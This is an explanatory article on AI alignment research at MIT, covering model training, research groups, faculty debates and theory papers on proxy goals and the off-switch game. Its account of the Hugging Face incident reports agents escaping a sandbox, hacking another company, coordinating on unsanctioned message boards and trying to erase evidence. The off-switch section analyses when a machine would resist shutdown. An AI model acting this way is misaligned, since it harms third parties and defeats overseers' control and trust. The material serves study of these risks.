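# AI alignment and risk research at MIT

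## MIT's AI risk groups and the ideas they work with

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has no single institute for artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Several groups work on the subject within their own disciplines. They include computer scientists, a physicist, a team that studies the economics of computing, a biologist, researchers who study how people use chatbots, and a student group. They share some vocabulary but no research programme, and they disagree about what AI is likely to do wrong. Much of their recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and is hard to follow without a rough idea of how companies build these models.

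### How engineers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are short words or pieces of longer ones. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights, so the probabilities are useless at first.

The first stage, pretraining, uses existing text such as web pages, books and computer code. A training program gives the model the beginning of a passage and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually followed. Suppose the passage begins "She put the kettle on to make" and the next word is "tea". If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.25, the error is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the error would be 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero. The program then calculates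 whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about tea, so any that the model ends up containing are there because they reduced the error.

A model at this stage continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So engineers add a second stage of training. People usually start by writing good answers to sample requests, and the engineers then train the model on those answers in the same way as before.

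Then comes feedback. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices engineers train a second network, the reward model, which assigns any answer a number *r*. In the standard version, the difference between two of these numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Engineers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Then the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from changing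 too much. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as a sum or code that has to pass a test. For these tasks, developers can reward correct results directly, without human judges, and since 2024 they have relied heavily on this method to improve their models at mathematics and programming. No such check exists for most of what people ask a chatbot. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, and the language model then trains on another network's estimate of what they would choose.

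### Reward, alignment, interpretability and existential risk

The number that training pushes upward is an example of a reward function, the numerical score that engineers train or program an AI system to maximise. A supermarket that ranks its cashiers by items scanned per minute has given them a reward function, but one that doesn't account for whether they break the eggs.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users or society want, which can differ from what it was told or rewarded to do. If a manager asks an assistant to clear her Friday, it might cancel everything, including a hospital appointment she waited four months for. An aligned assistant would move the meetings and keep the appointment, or ask her first. On his MIT home page, Dylan Hadfield-Menell sets the standard for alignment as "the goals and values of their users and of society as a whole". This standard is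 hard to meet because users and society can want different things. A chatbot that helps a poisoner is aligned with its user but not with society. A good part of the work at MIT concerns AI systems that do what a user wants when the user wants something harmful.

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Testing a network can reveal patterns in its behaviour, but knowing what causes them could help researchers predict what it will do in conditions they haven't tested. Examining a language model this way is a research problem in its own right, because the model consists of billions of weights that no person wrote by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the narrower term for working out which internal computations produce a given behaviour.

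The last term, existential risk, refers to a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. Permanence distinguishes it from most disasters, even terrible ones, because survivors can usually rebuild. In an existential catastrophe, either no one survives or the survivors no longer decide anything important. MIT's researchers differ widely on how likely AI is to cause one, and some of them work on much smaller harms.

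### How the university divides the work

MIT has five schools (architecture and planning, engineering, science, management, and the humanities and social sciences) and the Schwarzman College of Computing. MIT has tasked the College with connecting computing to every discipline at the university and teaching students in all of them to develop and use AI responsibly. Daniel Huttenlocher is its first dean, and MIT announced his appointment in 2019 (MIT News, *Dan Huttenlocher named inaugural dean of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing*).

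The Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) belongs to the College. On MIT's organisation chart, as of June 2026, the laboratory reports to Huttenlocher, and the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science reports to both him and the dean of engineering. A typical computer science professor therefore has a post in the department and a research group in CSAIL. The roboticist Daniela Rus directs the laboratory, according to MIT Sloan Executive Education's *Daniela Rus*.

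Sloan, the management school, is separate from the College but shares some research groups with it. The Operations Research Center reports to both deans. FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, is a joint venture of CSAIL and the Initiative on the Digital Economy, a Sloan research centre. The Media Lab, which houses the biologist and the chatbot researchers, is in the School of Architecture and Planning, and the physicist's department is in the School of Science. No one dean has authority over all of these people, which partly explains why they have never produced a common position on AI risk.

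Some of the groups formed around a single professor. For two of these, the table gives the year the professor came to MIT. A dash means there is no firm date.

| Group | Leader | Year of origin | Harm it studies | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Alignment Group (CSAIL) | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | – | AI systems that pursue the wrong goals | Theory of incomplete goals, work on human feedback and audits |
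| Madry's lab (CSAIL) | Aleksander Madry, on leave | 2015 (his arrival) | Models that fail when inputs change | Methods for training robust models |
| Tegmark's group (physics) | Max Tegmark | 2004 (his arrival; the AI work is later) | Loss of control over systems nobody understands | Mechanistic interpretability, proposals for provable safety |
| FutureTech (CSAIL and Sloan) | Neil Thompson | – | Published AI risks of every kind, and effects on work | AI Risk Repository, studies of progress in computing |
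| Sculpting Evolution (Media Lab) | Kevin Esvelt | – | Engineered pandemics, with or without AI help | Tests of AI models, biosecurity safeguards |
| Media Lab | Tod Machover, faculty director | 1985 | Loneliness and dependence among chatbot users | Experiments and surveys with users |
| Schwarzman College of Computing | Daniel Huttenlocher, dean | 2019 (first dean named) | None of its own | Teaching, and a home for CSAIL and other laboratories |
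| MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) | Students | – | Risks from advanced AI | Introductory course, student research |

### Who leads the groups in late 2026

Hadfield-Menell is an associate professor in the electrical engineering and computer science department. His Algorithmic Alignment Group is part of CSAIL's larger Embodied Intelligence Group, and its stated subjects include value learning (inferring what people want from what they do), incentives, recommendation systems and policy. On his home page, he instead emphasizes examining the insides of modern AI systems, learning reliably from human feedback, and the social structures that people need to oversee AI. Both lists concern the gap between the goal that designers write down and the one that people have.

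Aleksander Madry's group, in the same building, studies a different failure, in which a model is trained for a good goal, such as recognising what is in a photograph, but makes mistakes when someone alters a few pixels. Madry came to MIT in 2015 and took up machine learning shortly afterwards. MIT News describes his research as an effort to make machine learning systems more accurate, efficient and robust against errors. He also directed the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning, whose *Our Mission* calls for systems that withstand random and deliberate corruption of their inputs, and that people without machine learning expertise can understand and work with.

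Madry joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2023 and led its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. By 2024 he was on leave from directing the MIT centre and from co-leading the university's AI Policy Forum, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut. He left OpenAI in May 2026, but announced on October 19 that he would return to the company to work on safety with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) quotes him as writing that what he had thought was a departure "became more of a sabbatical". Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he remains on leave from his professorship. MIT CSAIL's *Logan Engstrom*, a graduate student's directory entry last updated in December 2025, still listed Madry as a lead of the project Reliable and Robust Machine Learning.

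Max Tegmark moved into AI research from cosmology. He came to MIT in 2004 after a post at the University of Pennsylvania, according to his World Science Festival profile. He now works at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*, his recent safety research concerns mechanistic interpretability and "guaranteed safe AI", an approach in which developers must prove mathematically that a system stays within set limits. Tegmark founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit separate from MIT that campaigns on AI policy, so news coverage of him may concern his advocacy rather than his work as a professor.

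Neil Thompson's FutureTech studies the technical and economic drivers of progress in computing. Thompson was previously an assistant professor at Sloan. A FutureTech team called the MIT AI Risk Initiative compiles what others have written about the dangers of AI. According to the team's *About Us* page, its database contains more than 1,600 risks drawn from more than 65 frameworks and papers. The team also classifies reported incidents in which AI has caused harm, and maps laws and policies with researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

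The initiative's staff differ from a typical CSAIL group. Its project director, Alexander Saeri, is a social psychologist with a joint post at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues include a specialist in systematic reviews, a researcher trained in clinical neuropsychology and a systems engineer. They mostly read, sort and survey, so their work shows what experts have said, and the database can include risks that no one has measured.

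Kevin Esvelt, a biochemist at the Media Lab, is best known for work on gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because offspring inherit them more often than chance would allow. His group is trying to breed mice on Nantucket that are immune to Lyme disease. MIT granted him tenure from July 1, 2026. MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure* (2026) also credits him with research on AI systems that can generate information about biological weapons. He worries about misuse, or what a malicious person could do with a helpful machine. That danger would remain even if Hadfield-Menell's group solved the problem of making machines helpful.

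The rest of the Media Lab, which dates from 1985, mixes engineering with design and the arts. Tod Machover, a composer who runs a group called Opera of the Future, became its first faculty director in July 2025, after Dava Newman stepped down as director. In the announcement from MIT Media Lab (2025), the dean of architecture and planning made Machover responsible for research integrity and faculty support, and left fundraising and administration to an executive director. Research groups at the Lab have studied loneliness and dependence among chatbot users, work that can be done without the terms used to discuss extinction risk.

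MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) is run by MIT students and has more than 300 active members, and its members and alumni have written 43 papers. Its introductory course requires no background in AI and takes two hours a week for eight weeks. The course covers trends in AI, the evidence that systems pursue unintended goals, and technical and political responses. People who have finished it, or who have similar experience, can apply for membership, which includes 24-hour access to an office and free computing power. Applicants need to live in the Boston area but don't have to study at MIT.

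## How MIT faculty disagree about the danger

The views of four MIT academics span most of the range of opinion on AI risk at the university. Max Tegmark expects machines smarter than people to escape human control, and wants companies to stop building them until they can show the machines are safe. Dylan Hadfield-Menell treats misalignment as a fault in systems that people already use, and one that better engineering and institutions can reduce. The economist Daron Acemoglu worries more about who directs the technology and who gains power from it than about extinction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people habitually overestimate what AI can do.

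These views overlap more than the public argument suggests. Tegmark and Acemoglu both see a place for narrow systems built for one purpose, for different reasons. But they drew opposite lessons from a break-in by OpenAI's models that came to light in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI system can find and exploit security flaws. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that the company hadn't released. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual tendency to refuse hacking requests, because the test can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task over many steps by running code and using tools without a person approving each step.

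OpenAI meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet access, but they broke out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how they then used many thousands of actions to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, through a previously unknown security flaw. The agents were looking for information that would help them beat the test, and some later tried to erase evidence of what they had done, according to CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI seems to have discovered only several days later that its own models were responsible.

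In late August, a 91-page report by independent researchers showed that the operation was much larger than the first accounts had suggested. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the swarm of about 1,200 agents had built message boards without permission, used them to plan the hack and the cover-up, and left tens of thousands of messages behind. By mid-September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its agents hacked other companies, and Meta had disclosed one.

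### Tegmark's case for stopping

Tegmark had been asking companies to slow down for more than three years by then. In March 2023 he organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing giant AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Six months later he told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the letter to stop the companies, and he described their executives as stuck in a "race to the bottom".

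*Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l'AI*, an Italian profile in Key4biz, reports that he now wants a halt to the most powerful models until there are adequate guarantees of control and safety, instead of for six months. A public campaign for a pause has collected more than 130,000 signatures, from researchers, technology executives and political figures who agree on little else. Tegmark makes an exception for AI built for a specific purpose, which he thinks has real benefits in medicine and science.

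Tegmark set out his reasoning on July 30, 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. His argument starts from the AI companies' stated goal of superintelligence, meaning machines that can do any task far better than people. The companies would first have to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated person. Such a system could also do AI research, and would soon do it better than the company's own staff. Each model could then design its successor without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks the result might before long be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of mice, and he compares the situation to a zoo, where the smarter species is the one outside the cages.

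Tegmark argues that machines could displace people without hating them. In an October interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, which InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reported in Ukrainian, he asked listeners to imagine robots that decide to cover California with data centres. The robots start demolishing houses, and when the residents resist, the robots treat them as an obstacle. He pointed out that people keep horses because they find them useful or likeable, but kill ants that get in the way. He would count the robots as a new species because they could clear land, build factories and make more robots. He also thinks anyone who expects people to stay in charge has to explain how people could control billions of machines that think faster than humans and share what they learn almost instantly.

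The zoo comparison is the weakest part of Tegmark's argument. Gorillas did not design humans, but engineers choose what to train an AI system on and what to connect it to. Tegmark can reply that OpenAI chose the task and built the sandbox, and its agents still attacked another company. He calls the break-in a "canary in the coal mine", an event that did no enormous harm but warns of worse. That seems fair as a point about confinement. But he also describes the agents as having goals of their own, and the evidence for that is thinner. By his own account, they spent four and a half days trying to complete a task OpenAI had given them, and although they used forbidden means, they were pursuing a score that OpenAI had told them to seek.

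In July Tegmark had said that people "might lose control". By the end of October he was telling the newspaper Corriere della Sera that they already had, a claim that went into the headline of L'Italiano's *«L’Ai è già fuori controllo». L’allarme di Tegmark, fisico del MIT* (2026). The fuller Greek account in Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* shows that much of his argument was about companies. He said that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google all understand the danger but can't stop because they don't trust one another, and he compared their position to a Greek tragedy. This is a claim that society has lost control of an industry, and it could be true even if every AI model did exactly what its owner wanted. It is easy to confuse with the claim that people have lost control of the models themselves, and Tegmark's headline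 phrase covers both.

### Acemoglu's faulty car

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, doesn't accept that the models are too advanced. He blames their training, which he thinks may be producing "distorted intelligence". In an October 2026 essay, published by The Korea Times as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* and by Social Europe as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he says he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better.

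Companies use reinforcement learning to improve measures such as user approval, time spent with the product, tasks completed and scores on standard tests. Each measure leaves something out. A model can raise its completion rate by cheating, or its approval rating by flattering the user, and training rewards it for doing so. Acemoglu suspects that training may also fit a model too closely to one measure and spoil its behaviour on something unrelated. Companies describe their models as generally intelligent but train them for coding, then legal work, then advanced mathematics, and each round alters the weights of the whole model. He says nobody can be sure of the effect because the models are so complex and opaque. If he is right, more training of this kind will make models brittle rather than superintelligent.

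He sees the break-in as a case of AI being like a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work, whereas the common view is of a supercar with a mind of its own that wants to take the wheel. Engines improved first because extra computing power improves them, and no such simple input improves the brakes.

Acemoglu's best evidence is a line from the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope of the test, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic likewise attributed its own breaches to "recklessness" in pursuing a task. The log fits Acemoglu's account well, since training that rewards finished tasks could easily produce an agent that ignores limits that stand in its way. It also suggests that a clearer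 instruction wouldn't have been enough, because the agent had identified the limit and went ahead anyway.

Acemoglu wants simpler measures that are harder to cheat on, and models or applications confined to one kind of work. He argues that a model that only does legal work shouldn't cause wider trouble while it pursues a legal score. But a model built only for security work might still have carried out the break-in, because ExploitGym was already a narrow test with a narrow score, and it measured hacking, the same skill the break-in involved. Narrow models probably help more in fields where the skill itself is fairly harmless, such as law, Acemoglu's example.

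In the essay, Acemoglu also asks whose objectives a well-behaved AI system would serve. The people who run AI companies have become far richer and more influential in recent years, and their interests differ from those of American workers or people in poorer countries. A model that obeyed its company perfectly would not change this. Acemoglu keeps this question separate from rogue superintelligence because the two call for different responses. He calls rogue superintelligence the "more urgent challenge", so he is less clearly opposed to Tegmark than his doubts about superintelligence might suggest.

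### Rogue machine or human error

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is not part of MIT, offered a diagnosis close to Acemoglu's. According to Common Dreams, she objected to the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI's disclosure because she thinks it stops people from distinguishing autonomy from a faulty reward function in a system that OpenAI had directed to do a task and given the access to do it. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes.

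Astral Codex Ten accepts most of the facts behind this objection: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and a better sandbox might have held. But it argues that misalignment "was always going to work" this way, with a machine doing what it was told in a way nobody wanted. Its example is an old thought experiment in which an AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction by converting the whole world into paperclips.

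Both sides agree that the agents were pursuing a score, so some of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". Hadfield-Menell's standard for alignment takes in society as well as the user, and by that standard the agents were misaligned whether or not anyone calls them rogue. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking, and presumably did not want them to break into another company to raise their score. His group studies this gap between a score and what people want, which exists in recommendation systems as much as in hacking agents. His work on interpretability, human feedback and oversight follows from that problem, and would be worth doing even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

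Khlaaf and Acemoglu disagree with Astral Codex Ten about whether the fault will go away. If it came from a poor reward function and an insecure sandbox, OpenAI can improve both. Astral Codex Ten expects the problem to return, because companies want agents that complete long tasks, and training a model to succeed at tasks gives it goals that training it to imitate human text did not. More capable models would then pursue those goals in more damaging ways. If companies release a series of more capable agents that stay within their limits, that would support Khlaaf and Acemoglu's view, provided that people outside the companies could check the record.

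Tegmark had the same argument with the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in a New York Post video. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, reports that they disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error caused the break-in. They agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, which is standard advice in computer security and applies whoever was right.

### The questions on which they part

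The first disagreement is over whether anyone can write down a goal well enough for a machine to pursue it safely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, gave CBS News an extreme example in which an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide gets rid of people. Acemoglu's remedy depends on the idea that a simple measure can be good enough if the job is narrow. Hadfield-Menell's group studies goals that leave something out, which happens in narrow jobs too. Even if the technical problem were solved, Acemoglu's question about whose objectives count would remain, because a complete statement of a company's goals would cover only what that company wants.

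They also differ over how to establish that a system is safe. Tegmark wants companies to demonstrate safety before release, as drug companies must, and cites thalidomide, which caused birth defects before governments tightened the rules. For the most powerful systems he favours mathematical proof. Acemoglu asks for better training, monitoring and measures, which could make a system safer without proving that it is safe. The break-in shows a limit of the comparison with drugs, because it happened during internal testing and involved a model that had not been released. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Tegmark's other proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement, would apply inside the laboratory.

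Tegmark's argument depends most on the speed of progress. He told Democracy Now! that a paper he co-wrote put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. These percentages depend on how the authors weighted different abilities, and the remaining 43 points may be much harder to gain than the 30 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Tegmark also said that most company leaders expected to reach AGI within about two years, though some thought it would take five. If Brooks is right that people overestimate AI's abilities, superintelligence would be further away than Tegmark expects, but that is less reassuring about the systems that exist now. The Nation noted that the Hugging Face agents got into another company's systems through good coordination and great persistence, without showing superhuman intelligence.

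MIT faculty also differ on which harms deserve attention first. Tegmark puts loss of control at the top, but his list also includes AI girlfriends for 11-year-olds, help for terrorists who want biological weapons, and the replacement of workers. Acemoglu sees a precedent in social media, where companies pursued growth and a few narrow metrics and did a lot of social damage without any superintelligence. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with machines, is concerned about machines that encourage people to become attached to them. She discussed them in October on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's own organisation.

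Finally, they disagree about who should act. Acemoglu's advice is mostly about how companies train and use their models. Tegmark thinks competition prevents companies from stopping, so governments have to make them stop. He often says that an American sandwich shop faces stricter safety rules than an AI company. Tegmark and Etzioni agree that self-regulation won't work. Tegmark has also looked for help outside politics, taking part in a Vatican meeting that worked on an AI safety appeal to the Pope.

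The usual objection to government limits on AI is that the United States would fall behind China. President Trump said in July that he didn't want to restrict American companies and come second. Tegmark answers that the Chinese government likes being in control and would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. China had already restricted AI companions that summer. He thinks the two countries could reach an agreement, as Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter did on nuclear weapons despite trusting each other very little. That comparison leaves out verification, which is harder for software than for missiles. Tegmark's debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, covered the risks of a ban by one country alone, as well as regulation and legal liability as alternatives to a moratorium.

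InternetUA reports that other critics complain that companies use warnings of apocalypse to lobby for strict rules, which would block cheaper open models and hold back competitors. This is a reasonable suspicion about an executive whose company would benefit from such rules. It applies less to Tegmark, who wants the largest companies to stop too.

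## Why a machine given an incomplete goal can do harm

Much of the theory behind the Algorithmic Alignment Group comes from four papers that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote at the University of California, Berkeley, before he came to MIT. All four start from the problem that the people who build an AI system can rarely write down everything they want from it. So they give it a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want but leaves part of it out.

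A thermostat does no harm, even though its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about. The Berkeley papers are about when such omissions start to cause harm, and what kind of machine would let people correct them.

### The proxy theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes that people value. Their example is a site that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility *U* rises with each attribute. Resources such as users' attention are limited, and a constraint function *C* expresses this limit. *C* also rises with each attribute, and it must stay at or below zero. On the site, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. If utility is the sum of the four, the best the site can do is 5 of each, for a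 total of 20.

The designers then give the machine a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes. Here they choose revenue and engagement and leave out diversity and well-being, which are harder to measure. The machine changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible. If it puts all the resources into revenue and engagement, each reaches about 7.07, and the total is only 14.1.

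Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the process has settled with diversity still slightly above its minimum. The machine could lower diversity a little more and use the user attention this frees to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. One is that the world can't keep changing forever in any direction and stay both possible and acceptable. Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of states

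$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Diminishing returns can make this true, because each extra unit of an attribute then adds less utility for the resources it uses. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, there is then some minimum for that attribute at which optimising the proxy pushes utility below that level. This holds whichever J attributes the designers name and however the machine goes about optimising them.

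In an illustrative example with two attributes (not from the paper), true utility is ln *x* + ln *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and *x* + *y* can be at most 10.

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

At first the machine can raise *x* without reducing *y*, because there are resources to spare. Anyone watching would conclude that *x* was an excellent proxy. Once *x* reaches 9, the spare resources are used up, and every further gain in *x* reduces *y*. The next 0.99 of *x* lowers utility by 4.5 units, and the loss keeps growing as *y* approaches zero. If something had kept *y* from falling below 1, the machine would have stopped at (9, 1), and people would have been better off than at the start.

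### Limited impact and repeated correction

One remedy is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In the example, *y* stays at 1, *x* rises to 9 and the machine stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. They also admit that it is hard to make a machine avoid affecting the many things that nobody has written down.

Holding the features left out of the goal constant may not even be desirable. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, imagined a garden with a growing tree whose height isn't part of the proxy goal. The machine would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The remedy therefore suits a world in which nothing changes unless the machine changes it.

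The other remedy is for a person to check the machine at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or turn it off. Checks alone guarantee very little, since the machine might wreck something valuable for a tiny gain before the first one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, sacrificing an omitted attribute only when the proxy benefits, and that it changes the world little between checks. The person then names as the new proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example the sensitivities are 1/*x* and 1/*y*. At (9, 1) an extra unit of *y* is worth nine times as much as one of *x*, so the person should switch the proxy to *y*. It should stay there until the sensitivities are equal at (5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 3.22.

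The same reviewer pointed out that the person needs to know the true utility function to calculate those sensitivities, and anyone who knew it could give it to the machine. This is a serious objection to the proof. People can often tell that something has got worse without being able to say how much they value it, but the guarantee doesn't cover corrections made on that basis.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

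A machine that made sensible guesses about what its designers left out would need fewer corrections. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, a robot has to reach a target on a map of dirt and grass. The designer writes a reward function to make it arrive quickly and stay off the grass. She doesn't anticipate that it might meet lava, so if it follows the reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

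In their model, a list of numbers *w* records how much each feature of the map matters. The designer's stated list is $\tilde w$, and the robot works out how probable each candidate for the true list is:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training map, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average count of each feature the robot would meet there if it followed the stated reward. The product $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ measures how good that behaviour would be if *w* were what the designer really wanted. A higher *β* means the robot treats the stated reward as stronger evidence of what the designer wanted, and *P*(*w*) is the probability it gave *w* before taking the stated reward into account. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ corrects for values of *w* under which almost any stated reward would have looked good.

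The training map contains no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the number for lava drops out of the calculation. A candidate that rates lava at −100 fits the evidence as well as one that rates it at +100. The robot can therefore infer that the designer's reward gives it no information about lava. It then draws a sample of candidates and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward among them, which takes it around the lava. The robot needs this caution because one that averaged the candidates would behave as if it were certain of the reward.

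In the simple tests, a robot using the method reliably avoided lava when it had a lava sensor. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw readings per square and no such sensor. Both this robot and one that took the reward literally did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot went wrong because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as a target. The robot using the method had a harder inference to make, because the designer's reward now applied to the labels and was no longer simply related to the raw readings. It had to find a reward that fitted the intended behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The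 true reward also has to be among the candidates the robot considers, because the robot can't allow for something that none of them includes.

### The off-switch game

Correction also works only if the machine accepts it. A machine that only maximises its reward has a reason to stop people from turning it off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would not disable its off switch.

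In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can go ahead without permission, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot's payoff is the action's value to the human, which only the human knows. Researchers call games with this structure assistance games.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, an informed human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which makes waiting the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the human always chooses correctly, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability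 to the action being good and some to it being bad.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If the human flipped a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead, which is worth 2. Real people fall between a coin flip and perfect judgment. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is less than 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4. A more confident robot stops waiting at a lower error rate, such as 5% if it is 95% sure that the action is good. When a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the robot defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

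A robot can be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But this can do harm when the robot is confident because its model of what people want leaves something out. If a human then stops it for a good reason, the robot will treat that as a mistake.

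*The Off-Switch Game* shows how the robot's uncertainty makes it defer, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot that is too uncertain would hand over so many decisions that it would be of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends information about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate what they want. When the human reasons imperfectly, uncertainty is still necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but it isn't sufficient, as the coin-flipping human shows.

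### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. An employer can't write a contract that covers everything an employee might face, for much the same reasons that a designer can't write a complete reward function. Nobody thinks of every circumstance, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't observe. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) conclude that flawed reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

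Some of the economists' advice applies directly to AI design. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on anything the test doesn't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. In the same way, a designer might weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed because it would otherwise outweigh the much less reliable reward for being considerate to other drivers. This practical answer to the proxy theorem doesn't require anyone to measure consideration accurately.

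Their main argument is that courts, customs and reputation supply terms that a written contract leaves out, while a robot's reward has no such support. Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows the owner might charge her for a broken vase or fire her, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it. A robot with the same incomplete reward has none of these reasons to avoid the vase, so it takes the direct path and breaks it.

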